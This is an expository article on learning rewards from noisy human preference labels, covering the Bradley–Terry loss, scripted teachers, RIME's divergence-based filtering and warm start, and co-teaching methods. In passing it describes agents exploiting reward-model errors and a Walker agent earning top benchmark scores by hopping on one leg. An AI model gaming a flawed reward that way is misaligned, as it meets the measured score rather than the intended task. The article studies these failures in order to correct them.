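# Filtering, flipping and mixing noisy preference labels in reinforcement learning

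## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how labels go wrong

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. Someone who cannot describe a backflip in joint angles can still watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. A program can estimate a reward function from enough of these choices, and the agent can train on the estimate. Developers of language models use the same idea, with two answers to a question instead of two clips.

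People sometimes choose wrongly because they tire, miss a detail or misunderstand the task, and their mistakes carry over into the estimated reward. Some defences work on one comparison at a time. Discarding leaves out a comparison whose label contradicts the program's current estimate, while flipping reverses such a label and trains on the result. Mixup blends comparisons and their labels, whether or not the labels look wrong, so that no single label has much influence. How well these defences work depends on how the labelling errors arose and how training uses the labels.

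### The training loop

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which ran three processes at the same time. An agent acted and learned from estimated rewards, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a neural network adjusted its reward estimates to fit the comparisons collected so far. A comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

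*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made the loop more efficient, and most of the defences against wrong labels build on its algorithm. The agent first explores without any labels, because an untrained agent only twitches and a teacher's comparison of two clips of twitching provides little information. It earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, equal to the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest stored state. After about 10,000 steps of this unsupervised pre-training, it has a range of movements worth comparing.

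The program then picks pairs of segments, short stretches of recorded states and actions, favouring pairs on which its predictions are uncertain. A teacher labels each pair. The program fits the reward model, a neural network that scores every state and action, to all the labels so far, and the agent trains on those scores. Because the agent also trains repeatedly on stored experience that older reward models scored, PEBBLE rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. The agent's new behaviour supplies the next pairs. In three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 error-free labels matched an agent trained on the true reward.

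### From scores to a prediction, and from a prediction to a loss

A label records a choice and the reward model produces scores, so training needs a bridge between them. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's scores over the steps of segment A. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns two such sums into the probability that a teacher prefers A to B:

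$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. A reward model used this way is called a preference predictor.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a label that favours A and y = 0 for a label that favours B, the loss on one comparison is

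$$L = -\,[\,y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \ln P(B \succ A)\,]$$

For a yes-or-no label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label. It also equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the label, which several defences use to decide which labels look suspicious.

Suppose a teacher compares two segments, A and B, of three steps each. The reward model scores the steps of A at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and those of B at 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The sums are 2.0 and 0.0, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the label favours A and 2.13 if it favours B. The correction to the score gap is proportional to the distance between prediction and label, which is 0.12 for a label favouring A and 0.88 for one favouring B. So if the teacher chose B by accident, the correction is more than seven times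 as large as the one the correct label would have produced.

### Scripted teachers

The effect of human mistakes is hard to measure because no one can check a label against the person's true preference. Researchers therefore mostly use scripted teachers, which are programs that label comparisons from a known reward function, with faults added on purpose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set of scripted teachers that has become standard.

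| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Mistake | Labels like the oracle, then reverses the label with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no label if both segments earn too little reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies the weight of a step by 0.9 for each step that follows it, and prefers the higher weighted total |

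Over a segment of 50 steps, the myopic teacher gives the first step less than 1% of the weight it gives the last. A sixth teacher, Stoc, draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards.

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and an older algorithm on two locomotion and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned well from the oracle and from the skip and equal teachers, whose labels are sometimes missing or undecided. They often did poorly with Stoc and with the mistake teacher, which gave wrong labels 10% of the time. On the four-legged Quadruped, the harder of the two locomotion tasks, the skip and equal teachers produced better agents than the oracle did.

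*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's results as the error rate rises. The Walker and Quadruped rows show the return per episode, out of a maximum of 1,000, and the other two rows show the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Labels | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
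| Button Press | 10,000 | 100 | 93 | 22 | 18 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37 | 37 | 20 | 16 |

The error-free column comes from a separate experiment, possibly with a different number of labels, and each figure averages only five runs with a wide spread (292 ± 166 for Quadruped at 10%). The often repeated claim that 10% of wrong labels ruins training fits Quadruped, which lost half its return, but it still looks too general. Walker lost about 15% at that error rate, and performance on Button Press barely fell until the error rate reached 20%, where it collapsed.

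### Why random errors do harm at all

On paper, random errors ought to be fairly benign. Suppose an error-free teacher would prefer A with probability p, and a careless one reverses the label with probability ε whatever the pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the careless teacher's probability of preferring A as the sum of two routes, a correct label left alone and an opposite label reversed:

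$$p' = p(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - p)\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and hence}\quad p' - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so p′ lies on the same side of one half as p. A predictor with unlimited data would still rank the better segment first, but with less confidence. In the example above, an error rate of 10% lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.80 and the score gap from 2.0 to 1.4. An error rate of 30% lowers them to 0.65 and 0.6.

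The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the flattened probabilities exactly. Large score gaps shrink by more than small ones, so the gaps no longer add up along a chain of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by building into their predictor a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which gives an error rate of 5% because half of random answers are right. They reasoned that a person's chance of making a mistake does not fall to zero even when one clip is much better.

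The comforting argument fails in practice because it assumes unlimited data. Most pairs get a single label, so there are no other labels on the same pair to correct a mistake. By a rough calculation, estimating p for nearly even pairs as precisely as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many when ε is 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.25 times at 30%.

Scarcity explains only part of the collapse in the table. By that formula, 1,000 labels at a 20% error rate carry slightly more information than 500 labels at 10%. The Walker results roughly agree, with Cheng and colleagues reporting a return of 656 for the larger, noisier set and 749 for the smaller one. On Button Press, 20,000 labels at 20% should also carry slightly more information than 10,000 at 10%, but the success rate was 26% with the larger set and 93% with the smaller one.

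One possible explanation is that the reward model memorises wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit individual mistakes later, and Cheng and colleagues base their defence on this finding. PEBBLE's reward models have three layers of 256 units, which gives them well over 100,000 adjustable weights, and they train repeatedly on the same few hundred or few thousand labels. They have ample capacity to fit every wrong label, and the loss produces the largest gradients for labels that disagree with the model's predictions.

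The agent then seeks out whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by δ per step on average, over the behaviour the agent shows, then the agent's estimate of long-run value is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. At the usual γ of 0.99, this bound is 100δ. The total error would be much smaller if the per-step errors cancelled out over time, but those the agent has learned to exploit may not.

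In interactive training, a wrong reward changes the policy, the policy changes the segments that teachers see, and those segments become the next training data. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) identifies this feedback as the reason the kind of error matters so much in this setting. Noisy labels don't change which examples an ordinary classifier is trained on.

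### Random, feature-dependent and consistent errors

So far, ε has been the same for every pair. Li and colleagues replace it with a function N(A, B), the probability that the label for the pair (A, B) is reversed. Errors are random if N is constant and feature-dependent if N varies with what the segments contain. For example, a teacher may confuse segments that look alike, overlook a small ball at the edge of the picture, or misjudge a robot whose joints jerk violently.

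With feature-dependent errors, ε must stay below one half for every pair, and the average can be below one half even when some pairs violate this condition. One of Li and colleagues' noise models reverses every label on the pairs whose predicted returns are closest and leaves the other labels unchanged. At an overall error rate of 10%, the labels are always right on 90% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 10%. More labels from this noise model would make a predictor more certain of the wrong order on those pairs.

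Error rates can also differ between annotators. Hosseini and colleagues distinguish annotators whose labels mostly agree with the intended reward, those whose labels are unrelated to it, and contrary annotators, who consistently prefer the worse segment. Labels with a 50% error rate carry no information, but labels with an error rate near 100% are almost as useful as perfect ones if someone notices and reverses them. Identifying contrary annotators requires a record of who labelled each pair. Without it, if the program assigns pairs at random and a quarter of the labels come from contrary annotators, the pooled data look just like data with random errors at a rate of 25%.

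### When people and the reference reward disagree

Scripted errors of 10% to 30% may be mild by comparison with real ones. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked human labels from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand, against the reward function that comes with the task. In the pen task the hand must turn a pen to a target position. The human preferences contradicted the reference reward in 60% of comparisons on one set of recordings, pen-human, and in 55% on another, pen-cloned. (The student annotators in the RIME experiments disagreed with an expert's reward nearly 40% of the time.)

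Yang and colleagues call this noise. If the errors were random, a reward model fitted to enough of these labels would rank behaviour backwards, because the factor 1 − 2ε is negative when the error rate ε is above one half. Yet agents trained on these labels did well by the reference reward. Yang and colleagues' proposed method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, and an older method scored 76 and 75, though a third scored only 4.5 and 14. When Yang and colleagues instead reversed labels at random in the Quadruped tasks, every method they tested performed worse as the error rate approached 50%.

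One explanation is that the annotators saw something worth preferring that the reference reward misses in a short clip. Another is that the labels were wrong but the agents still behaved decently because they learned from fixed recordings. This kind of training can produce decent behaviour even from a wrong reward, since the agent stays close to what the recordings contain. Yang and colleagues cite this "survival instinct" as their reason for running their main experiments on other data. The Adroit scores cannot settle which explanation is right, so the 60% is a reliable measure of disagreement with the reference reward but a poor measure of error in the labels.

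In other cases the people were more clearly right. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward for the two-legged Walker learned to move on one leg and still got top scores. Lee and colleagues instead used 200 human comparisons and got a gait that used both legs. Anyone who audited those comparisons against the benchmark reward would have to count a preference for the two-legged gait over a higher-scoring hop as a corrupted label. This problem cannot arise with a scripted teacher, because the reference reward is the teacher's goal by construction. With people, "corrupted" means only that a label differs from a reference that someone else chose, so a defence that discards or flips such labels may be removing the better judgement.

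## Discarding comparisons that contradict the predictor

When a preference predictor gives a label a probability of only 5%, either the label is wrong or the predictor is. Discarding is a bet that the label is wrong. Cheng and colleagues rely on this bet in RIME, and the case for it comes from image classification, where researchers have long used losses to sort good labels from bad. It runs in three steps:

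1. Neural networks learn regular patterns before they memorise errors.
2. Partway through training, therefore, clean labels have small losses.
3. A label with a large loss is therefore probably corrupted.

A large loss and a large divergence are equivalent here. Each step holds often enough to be useful, but each has exceptions, some of which are common in preference learning.

### Regular patterns before errors

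The best-known evidence is *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in two image collections with random ones and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Correct labels on similar images push the network's weights in similar directions, so they dominate the early updates. Once the network fits them, their gradients shrink and the wrong labels dominate instead. This explanation holds only if correct labels outnumber any particular kind of wrong label.

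*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that loss separates clean labels from corrupted ones in a simplified case, a two-layer network whose inputs combine a useful signal with random noise. At the end of an early stage of training, every clean label has a loss of at most ln 2 (about 0.69) and every corrupted label has a loss of at least ln 2, which is the loss when the network gives a label a probability of 50%. Later the network memorises many of the corrupted labels and the separation disappears. The proof covers only random errors and gives no practical way to compute when the early stage ends.

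The order can also reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 113 after replacing some of the answers with random ones. The networks began fitting the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. Liu and Lu saw the same order with several optimisers, and with a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Every update in these experiments used the whole training set. The result may not carry over to reward models, which usually train on small random batches, but it does show that the order depends on how a network trains.

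A more worrying exception is errors that look reasonable. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) mislabeled 40% of 50,000 small photographs, with a probability of error that depended on the image. They split the 20,000 wrong labels into five groups by how early a network learned them, and added each group separately to the 30,000 clean examples. All five training sets had the same error rate, about 12%, but the set with the earliest-learned errors produced the worst classifier. A typical early-learned error was a photograph of an aeroplane against a wide stretch of sea, labeled "ship". A filter that treats early-learned labels as correct will keep these errors.

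People probably make more such errors than random flipping produces. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human mistakes with synthetic ones at the same error rate and found that networks memorised the human mistakes more easily. It attributes this to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images. In preference learning, a comparable mistake would be to prefer the clip that looks faster when the speed comes from a fall.

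### Small losses for clean labels

A network that generally learns clean labels first may still learn some of them late. Pan and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs that paid workers had labelled, about 40% of them incorrectly. Some correctly labelled pictures of dogs had an average loss above 1.2 over the first 30 passes through the data, as high as that of cats mislabelled as dogs. A loss threshold low enough to discard those cats would also discard these dogs.

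Their remedy is to track how a prediction is changing as well as its current value, because the probability of a correct label tends to rise faster than that of any alternative, even while the loss on that label is still large. With only two possible labels, this means checking whether the label's probability is rising.

In preference learning, the hard examples include pairs whose two options are nearly equal in quality. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models for language-model answers on 25 random subsets of two collections of human preferences, to compare the predictions for a pair when it was and wasn't in the training data. The models fitted a training pair better when users' ratings of its two answers differed more. The training objective for one collection included that difference, which could have produced the pattern, but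 the pattern also appeared in the other collection, where the objective did not include it. A correct label on a close pair will therefore tend to keep a larger loss than a correct label on an easy one.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect reward model cannot reliably detect wrong labels on pairs with similar scores. The label that contradicts the predictor has a higher divergence than the label that agrees with it, and the difference is exactly the score gap. If a perfect model scores two segments 0.2 apart, it gives the right label a probability of 55% and a divergence of 0.60, while the wrong label has a divergence of 0.80, so a threshold can barely separate them. Errors on close pairs may do less damage, since the segments are almost equally good, but there are many of them because PEBBLE and RIME both tend to select pairs on which their predictions are uncertain.

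### Large divergence as a sign of error

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* that a label can have a large loss because it is wrong, or because it is correct but comes from a rare group that the filter has not yet let into training. The loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

In reinforcement learning, the rare group is often the agent's newest behaviour. Suppose a simulated walker has only shuffled and fallen, and the reward model has learned from those comparisons that a fast-moving torso is a bad sign. The walker then starts to run, and the teacher rightly prefers this to a shuffle. If the predictor gives the teacher's label a probability of 15%, the label's divergence is 1.90. A corrupted label on a familiar pair, where the predictor is 80% confident in the correct ranking, has a divergence of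 only 1.61. A threshold between the two would keep the corrupted label and discard the correct one, which would have taught the reward model about running.

Xia and colleagues deal with this by subtracting an allowance from each example's average loss. The allowance is larger for examples that have rarely been used in training, which gives them a chance to be selected. Their loss should then fall if their labels fit the general pattern. RIME has a weaker safeguard. It stores every comparison and reapplies its threshold at each update of the reward model, so a rejected comparison can return after others have changed the predictor. This helps only if enough comparisons involving the new behaviour initially pass the filter.

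A filter can also lose a whole category. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested a small-loss method on pictures of skin conditions, where 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. Early in training, the method discarded every clean example of two conditions, and the classifier's accuracy on both was zero. Similarly, in preference learning, Li and colleagues found that errors that depend on the segments being compared can make a noise-robust method perform worse than no defence at all.

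When most labels are clean, even a group of suspicious ones can be mostly clean. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a method for language models that reduces the weight of suspicious pairs, using a measure other than the loss to identify them. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, the average weight of the reversed pairs was 16.9% lower than that of the clean pairs, so the measure partly distinguished the two groups. But most of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were still clean.

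### The bound behind RIME

Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the small-loss argument a number. Assume that the loss on clean labels is never more than ρ. If p is the probability that the predictor gives to the clean label, then −ln p ≤ ρ, and so

$$p \ge e^{-\rho}$$

Now reverse the label. The predictor gives the reversed label a probability of 1 − p, which is at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so the divergence D of the corrupted label satisfies

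$$D = -\ln(1-p) \;\ge\; -\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \;\approx\; -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

The approximation is close when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.3, for example, the predictor gives every clean label a probability of at least 74%, so a reversed label gets at most 26% and has a divergence of at least 1.35. Any threshold between 0.30 and 1.35 would then separate clean labels from corrupted ones without error.

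| Largest clean loss, ρ | Lowest probability of a clean label | Least divergence of a corrupted label | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.30 | 74% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 37% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The two groups meet at ρ = ln 2 and overlap above that value. At ρ = 1, a clean label's divergence can be as high as 1.00 and a corrupted label's as low as 0.46, so a label with a divergence of 0.7 could be either.

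If ρ is below ln 2, the predictor gives every clean label a probability above 50%, so it already ranks all those pairs correctly. The theorem therefore guarantees a perfect filter only when the predictor makes no ranking mistakes on that data.

The derivation also applies the bound ρ to pairs with wrong labels, assuming that the predictor would have given their true labels a probability of at least e^(−ρ). This is reasonable until the predictor memorises the wrong labels. Their divergence is then small, and the bound no longer applies to them. So the theorem derives a threshold from the claim that networks learn clean labels first, but gives no further evidence for that claim.

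### The working threshold

ρ is unknown in practice, because finding the largest loss among clean labels would require knowing which labels are clean. After each update of the reward model, RIME estimates ρ as the largest divergence among the comparisons that its filter has kept and those whose labels it has flipped.

This estimate does not account for the filter's mistakes. If the filter rejects a clean label with a large loss, ρ excludes that loss. If it accepts a corrupted label and the reward model memorises it, the label's loss becomes small and ρ stays low. A low ρ raises the bound, so memorising a few wrong labels can lead the filter to accept more.

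At each update RIME keeps the comparisons whose divergence is below

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first two terms are the approximate bound, with α set to its theoretical value of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues also tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 on Walker with 30% of the labels wrong, and 0.5 worked best.

Before the first labels arrive, RIME sets ρ to infinity. This makes the approximate bound, −ln ρ + ρ/2, infinite, so the filter discards nothing. The exact bound would be zero, and the filter would reject everything. The approximate bound also never falls below 0.31, its value at ρ = 2, so RIME always keeps a label to which the predictor assigns a probability above 74%.

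The last term allows for unfamiliar behaviour. Here s_KL is the standard deviation of the divergences, which Cheng and colleagues expect to grow when new kinds of segment arrive and the losses fluctuate. The weight β_t starts at 3 and falls in a straight line to 1, where it stays:

$$\beta_t = \max(1,\; 3 - kt)$$

The value of k is 1/30 for locomotion tasks and 1/300 for manipulation tasks, so the decline takes 60 steps for locomotion and 600 for manipulation. On Walker, the reward model trains for about 150 to 200 passes, so the filter reaches its strictest weight roughly a third of the way through. If ρ is 0.3 and the spread is 0.5, for example, the threshold starts at 2.85, which keeps any label with a probability above 6%, and ends at 1.85, which keeps those above 16%.

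The extra tolerance lets some corrupted labels through, because it raises the threshold above the theorem's lower bound on their divergence. The spread is also an ambiguous signal of unfamiliar behaviour, because corrupted labels have large divergences and so increase it. A batch with many errors can therefore raise the threshold.

The threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press, which correspond to label probabilities of 38% and 49%. The Button Press filter therefore ended up keeping a label more or less when the predictor agreed with it, while the Walker filter also tolerated mild disagreement. Because the spread cannot be negative, a threshold of 0.711 with α = 0.5 requires ρ to be at least about 0.70. This is just above ln 2, and at that level the theorem no longer separates clean labels from corrupted ones.

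### How the threshold performed

Cheng and colleagues compared the moving threshold with five fixed ones at an error rate of 30%, with five runs each. The table gives returns for Walker and success percentages for Button Press, with standard deviations.

| Threshold | Keeps labels with a probability above | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 98 ± 92 | 37 ± 45 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 179 ± 165 | 65 ± 26 |
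| 0.9 | 41% | 256 ± 88 | 58 ± 42 |
| 1.1 | 33% | 468 ± 186 | 49 ± 38 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 325 ± 79 | 57 ± 34 |
| Moving (RIME) | 38% (Walker) or 49% (Button Press) at the end | 741 ± 139 | 80 ± 28 |

The advantage on Walker is large. On Button Press, 80 against 65 is within the spread of five runs, so it is weaker evidence.

PEBBLE, which has no filter, achieved a return of 431 on Walker with the same number of labels and the same error rate. Four of the five fixed thresholds did worse, so a badly set filter can do more harm than the errors it removes. On Button Press, where PEBBLE succeeded only 22% of the time, every fixed threshold had a higher average success rate.

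The fixed values of 0.9 and 1.1 lie on either side of the level at which the moving threshold settled on Walker, yet they scored only 256 and 468, so the final level can't explain RIME's result. A more likely reason is that the threshold starts out lenient, when the reward model has seen few comparisons and its disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

Another experiment tested discarding separately from the rest of RIME. Cheng and colleagues started with a version that had a pre-trained reward model (their "warm start") but didn't discard comparisons or flip labels. At a 30% error rate, adding only the discarding threshold raised the Walker return from 483 to 693 and Button Press success from 26% to 51%. At a 10% error rate, the gains were much smaller (821 to 842 on Walker and 93% to 97% on Button Press), and five runs are too few to distinguish them from chance.

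Cheng and colleagues also tried using the disagreement among the predictions of RIME's three reward models to allow for unfamiliar behaviour. On Walker with 30% errors, the spread of the divergences worked better than the disagreement, the two together, or no allowance. In principle the disagreement is more precise, because it could show which particular comparisons are unfamiliar, while the spread is a single figure for all the data. They suggest that the disagreement jumped whenever new labels arrived, making the filter too lenient on new data. This is likely, since RIME has the teacher label pairs on which the three models disagree. New comparisons would therefore get the most lenient thresholds whether or not their labels were right.

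Cheng and colleagues report that RIME is sensitive to the weight of the last term. They examined all of these settings only on Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% errors, the same conditions in which the moving threshold had its clearest advantage, so some of that advantage may come from tuning.

### The cost in correct labels

A filter removes correct labels along with wrong ones, and a simple case shows how many. Suppose the predictor ranks 80% of pairs correctly, 30% of labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The program keeps only the labels that agree with the predictor, roughly as RIME does at the end on Button Press. A label agrees when both are right or both are wrong:

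$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$$

So 62% of the data remain, and 0.56 / 0.62, or 90%, of the remaining labels are correct, compared with 70% before. The other 38% of the data go, and more than a third of the labels among them are correct. The balance changes with the quality of the predictor and with the error rate:

| Predictor correct | Error rate | Labels kept per 100 | Correct among those kept | Wrong labels discarded | Correct labels discarded |
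|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 54 | 78% | 18 | 28 |
| 80% | 30% | 62 | 90% | 24 | 14 |
| 95% | 30% | 68 | 98% | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 10% | 74 | 97% | 8 | 18 |

At an error rate of 10%, the same predictor discards 18 correct labels to remove 8 wrong ones. This may partly explain why the threshold added so little in RIME's experiments at that error rate.

The earlier rule, that random errors shrink the value of a label by a factor of (1 − 2ε)², does not apply to the labels that survive the filter, because their errors are no longer random. The filter has removed every wrong label from the pairs that the predictor ranks correctly and every correct label from the pairs that it ranks wrongly. At a 30% error rate, applying the rule anyway makes filtering look favourable, since 100 unfiltered labels are worth about 16 clean ones and the 62 that survive would be worth about 40. However,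 the predictor ranks 20 of the 100 pairs wrongly, and the 6 labels that the filter keeps for those pairs all agree with the predictor's mistake.

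## Coping with a predictor that is itself wrong

Those six wrong labels go back into training, where they make the predictor more certain of rankings it already had wrong. At the next update, it gives correct labels on the same pairs an even lower probability. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) calls this result confirmation bias and describes the problem as circular, because finding the wrong labels takes a good reward model, but the reward model has learned from the same labels.

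When a reward model is used to filter or correct its own training labels, its errors can reinforce themselves. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving the model a better starting point, by having another reward model select its training data, and by asking a reliable teacher about doubtful labels.

### An early mistake over two rounds

Suppose a simulated walker sometimes crouches and sometimes walks upright, the upright gait is better, and 30% of labels are wrong. The first round has five comparisons between the two gaits, and three of the labels wrongly favour crouching. At this error rate, three or more of five labels are wrong about one time in six.

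A reward model that fits these five labels gives crouching a 60% chance of being preferred. A filter that keeps only labels the predictor agrees with then discards the two correct labels. The second round adds 20 comparisons with errors at the usual rate, so 14 of the new labels favour the upright gait and 6 favour crouching.

| Labels used in training | Correct (upright) | Wrong (crouching) |
|---|---|---|
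| Round 1, no filter | 2 | 3 |
| Round 2, no filter | 16 | 9 |
| Round 1, with filter | 0 | 3 |
| Round 2, with filter | 0 | 9 |

The second round corrects the mistake without the filter, but with it all nine remaining labels are wrong, and further rounds would only add more wrong labels. The agent also learns to crouch, so later rounds contain fewer upright segments to compare.

In real training, other comparisons also affect the scores and may correct the predictor. A lenient early threshold like RIME's would keep the two correct labels from the first round, since the predictor still gives them a probability of 40%. But if the predictor is still wrong when the threshold tightens, the filter will start to discard the correct labels that could correct it.

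Methods that create their own labels run a similar risk. SURF, an extension of PEBBLE, uses its reward model to label extra pairs when the model's confidence is high enough, usually above 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that this amplifies a teacher's errors. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, SURF's return on Walker averaged 211 over five error rates, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and its success rate on Button Press was 43%, compared with PEBBLE's 50%. SURF also trains on cropped segments, so its own labels may not explain the whole difference.

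### Starting from a novelty bonus

PEBBLE's reward model starts with random weights, so its first disagreements with a teacher mean very little. RIME gives the reward model something to learn before any labels arrive. During the exploration phase, it trains the model to imitate the bonus that the agent earns for reaching unfamiliar states, which Cheng and colleagues call a warm start. The reward model's output lies between −1 and 1, so RIME rescales the bonus, r_int, using its mean r̄ and standard deviation σ:

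$$r_{\text{norm}}(s) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_{\text{int}}(s) - \bar r}{3\sigma},\; -1+\delta,\; 1-\delta\right)$$

A bonus 1.5 standard deviations above the mean becomes a target of 0.5, and anything more than three standard deviations above it becomes a target just under 1. The tiny constant δ keeps the targets off the limits themselves, which the model's output can approach but never reach. The reward model r̂ then minimises the squared error, averaged over the stored states and actions:

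$$L = \tfrac12\left(\hat r(s,a) - r_{\text{norm}}(s)\right)^2$$

The warm start is also meant to prevent a drop in performance when exploration ends and training on labels begins. At that point, PEBBLE keeps the agent's policy but resets its value network, which estimates the future reward each action will bring. The policy learns from these estimates. The new value network has to learn from a reward model trained on a few noisy labels, and its poor estimates can make the policy lose the movements it learned during exploration.

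Cheng and colleagues saw a sharp drop of this kind on Walker and Quadruped with 30% of labels wrong. In RIME, the reward model and the value network have both learned from the same bonus, so the program can carry them over with the policy. With this warm start, the drop was smaller and the agent recovered sooner. On Walker at that error rate, RIME's return was 741 with the warm start and 457 without it.

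An obvious objection to warm-starting the predictor on a novelty bonus is that novelty does not measure success at the task. The warm-started predictor gives a higher probability of being preferred to whichever segment contains more unusual states, and that probability can be close to 1. Suppose the states in segment A are on average 0.3 standard deviations more novel than those in B. If the model imitates the bonus accurately, A scores 0.1 more per step, or 5 more over a segment of 50 steps, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 99.3%. If the teacher correctly prefers B, the label has a divergence of 5 and would look like an obvious error.

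RIME has some protection against this, because its discarding threshold is infinite at the first update. The first batch of labels can therefore correct the preference for novelty before the filter rejects anything. On Walker with 30% errors, that batch has 100 labels, about 30 of them wrong.

The choice of tasks probably helped too. All six tasks in the main experiments involve walking, running or moving an object, and a robot doing these things reaches rarer states than one lying on the floor. Novelty would be a poor guide for a task such as standing still, and Cheng and colleagues did not test such a task.

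In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) start the reward model with no preference between states. After the agent explores, they train the model once to give every visited state the same score, such as 0.4. They tested this with error-free labels on small grids, where the agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one. With ordinary random initial weights, the agent did much better when the initial scores happened to point towards the goal than when they pointed elsewhere, so the labels did not fully correct a bad start. Equal scores gave better and more consistent results than random ones, though the comparison on the smaller grid averaged only three runs.

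Giving every state the same initial score is useful for a filter. Every label then gets a probability of 50%, so the filter treats all labels alike until the model has learned something from them. Nobody has yet compared this start with RIME's on noisy labels, and a grid of 49 squares is much simpler than a simulated robot.

### Selection by another model

Even with a better start, a reward model can reinforce its own later mistakes. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem in image classification by training two networks side by side. In each small batch of images, each network selects the examples on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. Because the networks have different starting weights, they make different mistakes, so an error in one network's selection does not feed straight back into that network.

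They tested it on handwritten digits against a method in which the networks do not exchange selections. The exchange raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 91.3% when half the labels were replaced at random by other digits, but from 80.9% to 87.6% when 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one particular other digit.

*TREND* brings this idea to preference-based reinforcement learning with three reward models. Let L_j(x) be the loss of model j on comparison x, and let q be the share of each batch D that the program keeps. Model j selects

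$$S_j = \underset{S \subseteq D,\;\; |S| \ge q|D|}{\arg\min}\;\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} L_j(x)$$

which amounts to the fraction q of the batch with the lowest losses. Model 2 trains on the selection made by model 1, model 3 on that of model 2, and model 1 on that of model 3. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, set q to 0.6, so each model passes on 60 comparisons out of every 100. RIME also has three reward models, but it averages their predictions and applies one filter to the result.

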